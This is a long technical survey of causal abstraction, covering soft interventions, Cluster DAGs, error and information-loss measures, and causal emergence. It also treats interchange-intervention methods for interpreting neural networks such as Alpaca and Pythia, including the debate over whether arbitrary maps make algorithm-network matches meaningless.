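An intervention on one member of a group of variables often can't be translated into an intervention on the coarse model, because it changes how a macro-variable behaves without fixing its value. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to such cases. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another that can still depend on the variable's existing causes but can't add new ones.

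One example is a circuit that adds two binary digits and writes the answer as two more digits. The coarse model has one variable for the answer, so 1 + 1 gives 2, which the circuit writes as 10. If someone fixes the last digit of the answer at 1, the answers to 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1 become 1, 1, 1 and 3 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The coarse equation changes from Y1 + Y2 to 2 × Y1 × Y2 + 1, so an ordinary intervention on the circuit becomes a soft intervention on the coarse model.

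A soft intervention on a detailed model can also become a hard intervention on the coarse one. Suppose the detailed model multiplies two whole numbers, and the coarse model records only whether each number is even. Doubling the second number is soft in the detailed model, but in the coarse model it sets "the second number is even" to true.

Soft interventions add a difficulty because several coarse interventions may fit the same detailed one. Suppose the two numbers are never both odd, and an intervention replaces their product with their sum. We could describe the sum as even "when both numbers are even" or "when both are even or both are odd". These descriptions differ only when both numbers are odd, which never happens. Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the equations to match in every state, including states the model never reaches. Only the second description meets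 this requirement, because the sum of two odd numbers is even.

When each macro-variable depends on its own group of detailed variables, the new coarse equation can be computed by taking any detailed state that corresponds to the given coarse values, applying the altered detailed equations to it, and translating the result back into coarse values. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) goes further and allows any operation that turns old equations into new ones, such as adding 1 to the old equation's output.

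### What happens to the graph?

All these definitions compare what the models predict. According to Zennaro's review, only one of the definitions proposed by 2022 required the coarse graph to preserve the direction of the detailed arrows. A separate line of work starts from the graph. A Cluster DAG (directed acyclic graph) sorts the variables into groups and draws an arrow from one group to another if any variable in the first has an arrow to any variable in the second. It treats hidden common causes the same way, and the resulting graph must not contain loops.

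*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) connects the graphical and functional approaches for models that satisfy faithfulness. If every micro-variable belongs to a group, each macro-variable keeps all the information in its group, and the two models give the same results for interventions on whole groups, then the coarse graph must be the Cluster DAG. Conversely, every Cluster DAG is the graph of some coarse model that matches the detailed one in this way.

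A Cluster DAG must assign every variable to a cluster, which can cause problems. In an example from Schooltink and Zennaro, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, and tar, which is unmeasured, causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. If we group tar with smoking, we can no longer intervene on smoking and pollution separately. If we group it with cancer, the graph gains an arrow from cancer to shortness of breath. They therefore introduce partial Cluster DAGs, which can leave variables out. Without tar, smoking and pollution each have arrows to both conditions, and a double-headed arrow joins the conditions because they share a cause that the graph no longer shows. Schooltink and Zennaro prove the same correspondence for these graphs.

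Most useful macro-variables discard information, so the Cluster DAG may contain arrows that are unnecessary in the coarse model. Suppose a drug raises HDL by 10 units and lowers LDL by 10. The Cluster DAG has an arrow from the drug to the cholesterol group, but the drug has no effect on total cholesterol.

### The same idea in category theory

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. Lorenz and Tull use it to put most of these definitions into one form. They treat a model as a way of answering queries, such as how likely yes is to win if someone sets the three group counts to values not yet chosen. For each coarse query Q_H and its detailed counterpart Q_L, an abstraction must satisfy

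τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X

where τ_X translates the inputs, τ_Y translates the outputs, and ∘ means that the operation on the right happens first. Coarsening the answer to the detailed query must give the same result as coarsening the inputs and then answering the coarse query. A category theorist would recognise this as a natural transformation, a standard way of relating two structures.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish abstractions by the direction in which they translate queries. An upward abstraction starts with a specific detailed intervention, such as making voters 1 to 20 vote yes and voters 21 to 33 vote no, and looks for its coarse counterpart. Exact transformations are upward abstractions. A downward abstraction starts with a coarse query, such as one about setting the first group's count, and translates it into a query about setting all the votes in that group. Lorenz and Tull think the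 downward form is more fundamental for many definitions, including constructive abstraction.

The direction matters in practice for averages. A downward abstraction never has to translate "set W1 to 1", because no coarse query involves W1. The averages that Rubenstein and colleagues use therefore qualify as a downward abstraction under the condition they place on the weights.

Working with queries also led Lorenz and Tull to a stricter definition, mechanism-level abstraction. A constructive abstraction must predict the effects of interventions correctly, and a mechanism-level abstraction must also match each coarse equation to a piece of the detailed model. Lorenz and Tull prove which groupings of the micro-variables allow this, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet the requirement. They say Englberger and Dhami's main definition amounts to mechanism-level abstraction after an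 error in it is corrected.

The new framework covers more kinds of model, including quantum circuits, but it doesn't provide a way to choose the groups of micro-variables. Neither does *Neural Causal Abstractions*, which builds macro-variables from groups that someone has already picked.

### Recent uses

Researchers have started to apply these definitions to problems where the right level of description is in dispute. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) takes up the objection that race can't be a cause in a causal model because its effects aren't separable from those of the attributes associated with it. It drops the assumption that all relevant variables belong in a single model, and treats race as an abstraction of lower-level attributes. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group of agents behaves like a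 single agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels, and tried to predict the results from a coarse model in which each country was one agent with its own preferences. Compared with a baseline that assumed the levels never change, the coarse model's error was 89% smaller when each country adopted its median voter's choice, but 9% larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) fit several detailed models into different parts of one coarse model. Their example combines a study of hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes with another of wolves, eagles, two species of deer, and squirrels. Neither covers the whole ecosystem, so they drop the requirement that a single detailed model account for every coarse variable.

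## If several coarse models are acceptable, what selects one?

Exactness alone doesn't determine how much detail to keep, since it allows both a perfect copy of the detailed model and the constant map, which sends every state to the same value and predicts nothing. Beckers and Halpern's stricter τ-abstraction requires the map to reach every coarse state, but it also allows the constant map, which reaches the only coarse state.

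*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives the example of a laboratory that wants to simplify its model of lung cancer. One candidate keeps smoking and a health index, and has an error of about 0.385. Another has a single variable and an error of 0, because the error compares the effects of variables on each other and a single variable has no others to affect. If the laboratory chose by error alone, it would pick the single-variable model, which has no information about how one variable affects another.

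### How wrong is the coarse model?

Most useful coarse models are slightly wrong. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases, and Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) point out that the El Niño model of Chalupka and colleagues only approximates the detailed data. Their paper, *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measures how far apart two models are instead of testing whether they agree.

Given a distance d between coarse states, the error is the largest gap between the two routes, intervening and then coarsening or the reverse, over all allowed interventions i and settings u of the outside factors:

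max over i and u of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

Here τ_U is the translation of the outside factors that makes the error smallest. The coarse model is a τ-α approximate abstraction if the error is at most α. When α is 0, it is an exact τ-abstraction.

If we know how probable the settings of the outside factors are, we can average over them instead of taking the worst case. We can also average over interventions, and the choice matters a lot. In the earlier example, each unit of W1 adds 1 to the total of the Zs and each unit of W2 adds 3, so the average of W has no single effect on the average of Z. We could still use the compromise "average of Z = 2 × average of W". If the allowed interventions set W1 and W2 to whole numbers from 0 to 4, and we ignore the noise, this prediction is off by half the difference between W1 and W2.

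| How we measure the error | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst of the 25 settings | 2 |
| Mean over the 25 settings | 0.8 |
| Mean over the settings that give the same average of W, for the worst such average | 1.2 |
| Same, if whatever sets the average always makes W1 and W2 equal | 0 |

The average of Z ranges from 0 to 8, so an error of 2 might be unacceptable and one of 0.8 tolerable.

Beckers and colleagues argue that the worst case is often the wrong standard. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, although that could produce the right average. If the heater has a fan, it probably spreads the heat fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues represent this knowledge with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that each detailed intervention carries out a given coarse one. Zhu and colleagues' shop example also required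 such a distribution.

The distribution can also change which coarse model is best. If W1 stays at 0 and experimenters can raise only W2, the compromise is wrong whenever they raise it, while "average of Z = 3 × average of W" is exact. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023), which learns state maps from data, weights all interventions equally by default but lets the modeller give more weight to those of particular interest.

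Beckers and colleagues also let the researcher choose how to measure distance. One researcher may care about errors in predicted height but not in predicted gender, while another may care about the reverse. Someone mainly worried about large errors can measure the probability of an error above some size.

A coarse model can be wrong because of its equations or because of how it groups the micro-variables. Suppose X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3, and a coarse model puts X1 and X3 into one variable. That variable is both a cause and an effect of X2, so no model without loops can be exact with this grouping, whatever its equations. Beckers and colleagues show that if each macro-variable has its own group of micro-variables, one can always make the coarse model exact by changing the detailed equations instead, though the new equations may be far from the true ones.

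### How much does the coarse model leave out?

A coarse model can easily have a small error if it contains little information, so Zennaro and colleagues also measure the information it loses. Each of their four measures compares a calculation made with the detailed model to one made with the coarse model.

| Measure | Description of the cause | Description of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Detailed | Coarse |
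| Interventional information loss | Detailed | Detailed |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | Coarse | Coarse |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | Coarse | Detailed |

Interventional consistency is the error from the lung cancer example. It matters, for instance, when two laboratories send results to the same decision tool and want the tool to treat their patients alike. Information loss matters when a laboratory replaces a computationally demanding part of its own calculation with the coarse model and needs to recover the detailed results from it.

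For example, suppose a switch always controls a lamp, and a coarse model keeps both variables but gives each only one value. Its interventional consistency error is 0. To measure information loss, the method translates the coarse model's prediction back into "on" or "off" by spreading the probability evenly over the two. In the detailed model, the lamp is certainly on when the switch is. The distance that Zennaro and colleagues use ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and these two predictions are about 0.56 apart.

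They admit that spreading the probability evenly may be physically meaningless, as it would be for the heater. The researcher also has to choose the distance measure, which pairs of variables to check, whether to report the worst error or the mean, and how much information to give up for a simpler model.

Sometimes a researcher wants only a causal graph. Climate scientists who ask whether Pacific sea temperatures affect air pressure over the Atlantic often reduce each temperature or pressure map to a few numbers, such as an average or the pattern that accounts for most of the variation. They will miss a causal link that runs between less prominent patterns. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* that whether a summary is suitable for finding the graph is separate from whether it is a causal abstraction. Their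 scores measure how well the independencies among the summaries fit those among the full maps, and their Adag procedure adjusts the summaries until the score is good enough.

### Can a metric recognise a bad abstraction?

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics for scoring a coarse model. They used ten simulated systems with well-established coarse explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a transistor circuit and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. For each system, they wrote down a detailed model, a coarse model and the map between them, then altered something to create an invalid version. They wanted a metric to give an error of at most 0.10 to the valid version and at least 0.15 to the invalid one.

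Many of the metrics worked on only some systems. Metrics that compare observed outputs, or the information that two models contain, often missed invalid versions or gave high errors to valid ones. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best.

The researchers then ran six controlled tests, 100 times each, in which the invalid version looked the same as the valid one under observation or differed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular metric for neural networks, detected two of the six failures, while the researchers' own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), detected all six. CAE is the average difference between the two routes over a random sample of interventions, some of which disturb the micro-variables that the map leaves out. If disturbing them changes the coarse result, the map should not leave them out. The researchers call this check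 a test of faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption about independencies. Without the check, CAE missed two failures.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad abstraction almost every time, though the gas needed more. The more rarely a coarse model fails, the more interventions it takes to detect the failure. In one test, a neural network ranked the items in a list, and a wrong coarse model erred only when the first item was the smallest. That happens less often in longer lists, so a 95% chance of detection required about 2.5 interventions per item.

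This makes CAE useful for rejecting wrong models, but it can't be used to select one of several valid models. The benchmark includes two valid coarse models of the same microprocessor, one made of logic gates and the other of program instructions, and both should pass. Méloux and colleagues leave open which valid abstractions are also good explanations.

### Can a coarse description have stronger causes?

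Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, propose choosing the description in which causal relations are strongest. They measure strength by effective information. Imagine an experimenter who sets the system to each of its states equally often. Effective information is the number of bits that the state she sets provides about the state that follows:

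effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state she set)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier. Effective information is high when each state reliably leads to an outcome of its own.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 4 it never moves. If an experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, an entropy of 2 bits. Setting state 4 leaves no uncertainty about the next state, and setting any other state leaves three equally likely outcomes, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

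Merging states 1 to 3 into a single state, A, gives a model in which A always leads to A and 4 always leads to 4. If the experimenter sets each state half the time, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit and her choice determines it completely, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel and colleagues call such a gain causal emergence. They accept that the detailed mechanisms fully determine the coarse ones, but argue that the coarse model can still be the better causal model. The criterion also rules out the constant map, which has 0 bits of effective information.

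But in this example all of the gain comes from a change in the weights. State 4 gets a quarter of the trials in the detailed experiment and half in the coarse one. If the experimenter instead sets A three-quarters of the time and 4 a quarter of the time, the next state has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the effective information is again 0.81 bits. If she keeps all four states but sets state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the detailed description also gives 1 bit. In general, merging states cannot increase this kind of information if the weights stay the same.

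Hoel (2016) relates causal emergence to channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel can carry when the sender chooses the best mixture of inputs. The capacity of the four-state system is 1 bit. Weighting the four states equally transmits less than 1 bit, while weighting the two merged states equally transmits the full bit. This explains why the merged model scores higher, but the 1 bit is the capacity of the detailed system, and merging states is only one way to reach it.

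Weighting states equally also makes the result depend on how the states are divided. If state 4 turns out to be three states among which the system moves at random, the detailed description has six states and 1 bit of effective information, so merging gains nothing.

### Ambiguity again

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, trace the trouble in Hoel's account to its averaging steps and to this equal weighting, which doesn't come from the system under study. They also show that the resulting macro-variables can be ambiguous, and that leaving out a variable and then coarsening can give a different answer from coarsening first. A variation on the four-state system, with invented numbers, has both problems:

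| Current state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging states 1 to 3 into a single state A raises the effective information from 0.74 to 0.89 bits, so the criterion favours the merger. But "set the system to A" is now ambiguous, because the chance of moving to state 4 is 10% if the system is put in state 3 and zero if it is put in state 1 or 2. Causal feature learning would keep state 3 separate because of this difference.

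The probability that the system is in state 4 two steps after someone sets it to A depends on whether we merge the states before or after skipping the intermediate step. If we skip the step first, using the detailed states, and then average over the three ways of setting A, the probability is 5%. If we merge the states first, A has a 1 in 30 chance of moving to 4 at each step, which gives 6.6% after two steps.

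Hoel has since answered some of the criticism. *Consilience in Causation* examines more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and finds cases of causal emergence with all of them. Effective information is the most conservative. The effect therefore isn't specific to one measure, but the ambiguity remains because it comes from the merged variable and not from the choice of measure.

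Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges that critics object to the equal weighting and builds a new version of the theory on two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that it produces the effect. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect would occur if one of the other possible causes had occurred instead. The score is the average sufficiency plus the average necessity, minus 1. For the original four-state system, it can be compared with effective information:

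| Measure | Four states | Two states, equal weights | Two states, weights 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective information, in bits | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Sufficiency and necessity score | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel still weights all states equally at each scale, but in this example the new score rises whichever weights we use for the merged states. It rises mainly because "somewhere among 1, 2 and 3" is easier to predict than the exact state. Hoel considers this a real causal difference. If a thermostat reads 20°C, the room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles wasn't, since many other arrangements would have produced it. The score is close to a numerical version of Yablo's proportionality. A critic could reply that the coarse description scores better because it answers an easier question.

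In the new theory, Hoel also stops looking for a single best scale. A researcher chooses a sequence of mergers and credits each step with the increase in the score. If she first merges states 1 and 2, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.52, and adding state 3 raises it to 1, so the description that merges only 1 and 2 is credited with 0.19. But she could just as well have started with 1 and 3, and that description would have received the credit instead. Hoel also discards coarse descriptions whose behaviour over time doesn't match that of the detailed system, which should remove some of the ambiguous ones.

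### Which summary of the past matters?

In data that change over time, a poor summary can misrepresent even a simple causal relation. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, study two quantities, X and Y, that follow these rules:

- X(t+1) = αX(t) + noise
- Y(t+1) = βX(t) + γY(t) + noise

X could be rainfall and Y soil moisture, both in millimetres above or below normal. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, so the soil keeps half of its extra moisture each day and gains the previous day's extra rain. On days with 1 mm of extra rain, the soil is on average 0.67 mm wetter than normal. If a sprinkler provides 1 mm of extra water every day, the soil ends up 2 mm wetter than normal. No model with just an arrow from "rain" to "soil moisture" gives both numbers, even though rain affects the soil and not the reverse. The numbers differ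 because the intervention changes the rain on every day, while the observation concerns a single day's rain.

Pairing today's soil moisture with a weighted sum of past rain solves the problem. The sum is yesterday's rain, plus half the rain from the day before, plus a quarter of the rain from the day before that, and so on. Soil moisture equals this sum plus independent noise, whether the water came from rain or the sprinkler. With 1 mm a day, the sum is 2 mm. Any other watering schedule with the same sum has the same effect, so the variable is unambiguous and the transformation is exact.

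Janzing and colleagues prove that every weighted sum of Y over time has a matching weighted sum of X. The weights usually differ, which they find somewhat disturbing, but they nearly match for regular cycles. A weekly cycle in rainfall affects only the weekly cycle in soil moisture, and a yearly cycle only the yearly one, with an error that shrinks as the record gets longer. The result requires the rules to be linear and to stay the same over time.

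This narrows the choice of variables but doesn't eliminate it. Once someone decides which summary of soil moisture matters, the system determines the matching summary of rain. But a farmer worried about today's crops and a hydrologist studying yearly cycles would end up with different pairs of variables, both valid.

### Letting an agent's preferences decide

Kinney and Watson, in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, think that causal feature learning goes wrong because it ignores what people want. Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke Marlboro, another brand or nothing. The table shows made-up probabilities for the age at which the person dies:

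| Choice | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 90 | Over 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

Causal feature learning gives two results that few people would want. It keeps the two kinds of smoking separate because they lead to slightly different outcome probabilities, and it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90 because the two are equally probable under each choice.

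Kinney and Watson add a table of utilities, which measure how much the person values each combination of choice and outcome. They merge two outcomes only if the person values them equally under every choice, so early and late death stay separate. They merge two choices if both have the highest expected utility, or if neither does. The expected utilities here are about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for the other brand. They therefore merge the two kinds of smoking, and the person loses nothing by ignoring the difference.

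This rule always leaves the cause with at most two values, "best" and "not best", so it merges a slightly inferior choice with a disastrous one. The merged variable also stops being useful if the best choice becomes unavailable. Someone who can't quit smoking and wants to choose a brand would need the distinctions between brands that the rule removed. The variable depends on whose utilities are used, so a pension fund that cares only about whether people live past 70 would get a different variable from the same probabilities.

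### Does the choice need an agent?

Some of these criteria refer to someone's aims, and others refer only to the system as described:

| Criterion | Does it mention an agent? | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate abstraction | Yes | A distance and a tolerance |
| Consistency and information loss | Yes | The task the model is for |
| Scores for causal discovery | Yes | The required score |
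| Expected utility | Yes | The value of each outcome |
| Causal partition | No | The effect |
| Effective information | No | The list of states |
| Sufficiency and necessity | No | The list of states and the order of mergers |
| Matching summaries over time | No | The summary of the effect |

The intervention distribution can represent either facts about the world or the modeller's priorities. For Beckers and colleagues, it describes how interventions happen, such as how a heater with a fan spreads its heat. Felekis and colleagues let the modeller use it to specify which interventions are important. Two engineers who disagree about how the heater spreads heat can settle the question by measuring temperatures, but measurements won't settle how much a cold corner matters, so they may reasonably choose different models of the same room.

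## Does a close match still mean anything if the map can be any function?

In most of the examples so far, someone wrote down the state map first, such as adding HDL to LDL, and then checked the coarse model against the detailed one. Researchers who study artificial neural networks usually let a computer search for the map. A neural network consists of layers of units, each holding a number. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to it. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers, but the weights don't show how it reaches them.

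A neural network is close to ideal as a detailed causal model. Every equation is known, and a researcher can set any unit to any value and rerun the network thousands of times. For this reason, abstraction maps are now mainly applied to neural networks.

### Swapping part of the state

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They told it to say yes if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. One hypothesis is that Alpaca computes two variables, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and says yes if both are true.

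To test the hypothesis, a researcher aligns each variable with a part of the network's internal state, meaning the numbers its units hold at some layer. She then runs the network on two prompts and copies one part of the state from one run into the other. The algorithm predicts what should happen:

| Prompt | Above $1.30? | Below $8.55? | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.50 | yes | no | no |
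| $3.50 | yes | yes | yes |
| $9.50, with "below $8.55?" copied from the $3.50 run | yes | yes | yes |

If the hypothesis and the alignment are right, Alpaca should now output "yes" for $9.50. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. It is one of the metrics that Méloux and colleagues tested.

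### Why rotate the state first?

A swap can fail because the researcher copied the wrong part of the state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two internal units:

- H1 = 0.94 × input 1 − 0.34 × input 2
- H2 = 0.34 × input 1 + 0.94 × input 2

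The network outputs yes if H1 + H2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. An obvious algorithm stores each input in its own variable and outputs yes if both are 1. Suppose we align the first variable with H1 and the second with H2.

With inputs (0, 1), the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. With inputs (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Copying H1 from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should make the first input count as 1, so the algorithm predicts yes. But the units now hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network outputs no.

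The swap works if we first rotate the state by 20 degrees, which gives two new coordinates:

- Y1 = 0.94 × H1 + 0.34 × H2
- Y2 = −0.34 × H1 + 0.94 × H2

Apart from rounding, Y1 equals input 1 and Y2 equals input 2. The (0, 1) run has coordinates (0, 1), and copying Y1 from the (1, 1) run changes them to (1, 1). Rotating back gives unit values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network outputs yes. Across the 16 ways to choose the two runs, copying H1 gives the predicted answer in 15, and copying Y1 gives it in all 16.

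Rotating a network's coordinates is the same kind of redescription that turned the positions of Spirtes's particles into mixtures. Here, though, the units that the engineer built are the mixtures, and the rotated coordinates are the useful variables. Networks often spread one piece of information over many units and use each unit for several purposes, so a variable of the algorithm may not correspond to any separate group of units. Researchers therefore treat the rotated coordinates as the micro-variables and look for a constructive abstraction, in which each macro-variable has its own group of micro-variables.

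Nobody can work out the right rotation of a large network's internal state by hand, so Geiger and colleagues learn it with distributed alignment search. This method keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the rotation so that swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts as often as possible. In Alpaca, the state at each position in the text has 4,096 numbers, so the rotation is a table of about 16.8 million numbers.

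The test network sees four objects and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The hypothesis was that it works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. When the variables were groups of units, a search found an accuracy of at most 0.60. With a learned rotation, accuracy reached 1.00 in the first layer. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and does the rest of the computation in the last step, stayed near 0.50, which is chance.

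Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms for the price task. All four always give the correct answer, so we can't use Alpaca's ordinary answers, which were right 85% of the time, to distinguish the algorithms.

| What the algorithm stores | Best accuracy of swaps | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both comparisons | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
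| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

### Any algorithm, any network

The computer chooses the rotation to make the hypothesis come true, so it might make a false hypothesis come true as well. The definition of abstraction doesn't require a rotation either. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any function that loses no information. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, with perfect accuracy on swaps, under five assumptions:

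- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

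Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are mild. For example, they prove that language models with a standard architecture almost certainly meet the second assumption before training, if the weights are exact real numbers.

The two-unit network shows how such a match can arise. Consider an algorithm that checks whether the inputs are equal, and then says yes if they are equal and the first input is 1. It always gives the right answer, but the network does nothing like it. The network only adds up its inputs with different weights and compares the total with a threshold. Now let the map be a lookup table from the network's four states to two new coordinates:

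| Inputs | Are they equal? | First input | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | yes |

Copying "are they equal?" from the (0, 0) run into the (1, 0) run gives the coordinates 1 and 1. The table translates these back into the state for (1, 1), and the network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts. All 16 swaps succeed.

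The general proof works similarly. Since each input produces a different state, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the state and set a coordinate to the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can translate the mixed coordinates into any state that leads to the predicted answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

No rotation or other linear map, whose coordinates are weighted sums of the units, could do this for the equality algorithm. In the (1, 0) run, the algorithm predicts that copying the coordinate from either (0, 0) or (1, 1) will change the answer to yes. Under a linear map, the effects of changing each input add up, so copying the coordinate from (0, 1), where both inputs differ, would push the total even further towards yes. But the algorithm predicts no.

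So the same test can reject the equality algorithm if we allow only linear maps, but not if we allow lookup tables. A match is evidence about a network only to the extent that a wrong algorithm would have failed to match, which depends on the maps we allow.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that a computer can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested what computers do find with three kinds of map: the units themselves, rotations, and a second, reversible neural network. On the task with four objects, rotations matched the two-comparison algorithm well in early layers and much worse in the third. With the reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the original network keeps the comparisons depended on the kind of map.

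Even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex maps reached an accuracy above 0.80, where chance is 0.50.

Their other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm matched all four to some degree. Before any training, it matched models of every size with 100% accuracy.

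These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Here, the map probably solved the task. A network with random weights still carries information about its input, and a powerful map can learn to extract the relevant part and push the network towards the right name.

According to the theorem, the algorithm that stores the first object should match as well as any other, but its accuracy stayed near 0.50 even with the reversible network. The map got above 0.99 on its own training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but no higher than 0.55 when there were 1.28 million. The map that the theorem describes amounts to memorising the network's states, and the trained map didn't have the capacity to memorise so many.

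### Does the match hold on new inputs?

If a map can succeed by memorising, we could require it to work on inputs it hasn't seen. In the Pythia experiment, the map failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences.

Wu and colleagues had already run checks like this. They trained a rotation on prompts with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 with the original limits and 0.95 with the new ones. For the algorithm with both comparisons, adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no, lowered accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.83. For a language model with random weights, the best accuracy was 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0 in all of these checks.

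Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply to the theorem, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), centers on new inputs. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. They accept this conclusion for neural networks. Whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations are permitted, and if there are no limits, every network implements every algorithm. Even a bizarre translation gives a researcher real control over the network, because every intervention on the algorithm corresponds to some operation on the network that has the predicted effect.

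In their view, a bizarre translation lacks explanatory value. We usually want to explain more than the answers we have already seen. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we think she does it by judging whether each pair is the same, we expect her to cope with pairs of arrows too. An algorithm explains a network's success if it supports this kind of prediction about new cases. By this standard, the claim that the two-unit network checks whether its inputs are equal is true relative to lookup tables but explains nothing about the network.

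Whether a map passes a test on new examples depends on how those examples differ from the training data. Sutter and colleagues tested maps for untrained networks on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, and the maps passed. They failed only when the names changed. Researchers can use the algorithm to choose which changes to test, since one that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names, but they still have to think of each change and test it.

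### Can several algorithms share a network?

An accuracy of 0.78 could mean that an algorithm is roughly right about every input, or exactly right about some inputs and wrong about others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained a small language model to add three numbers. Up to the fourth layer, the model's state matched an algorithm that had not yet added anything. By the eleventh, it matched only an algorithm that had added all three. In the layers between, algorithms that had added two of the numbers matched on some inputs but not others.

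They therefore combine the algorithms into one model that uses different algorithms for different inputs, and none for inputs that no algorithm fits. With no algorithm, the model has no internal variables to be wrong about, just as the constant map can't be wrong about anything. So they report both the share of inputs that the combined model explains and its accuracy on those inputs. A researcher can increase one at the expense of the other.

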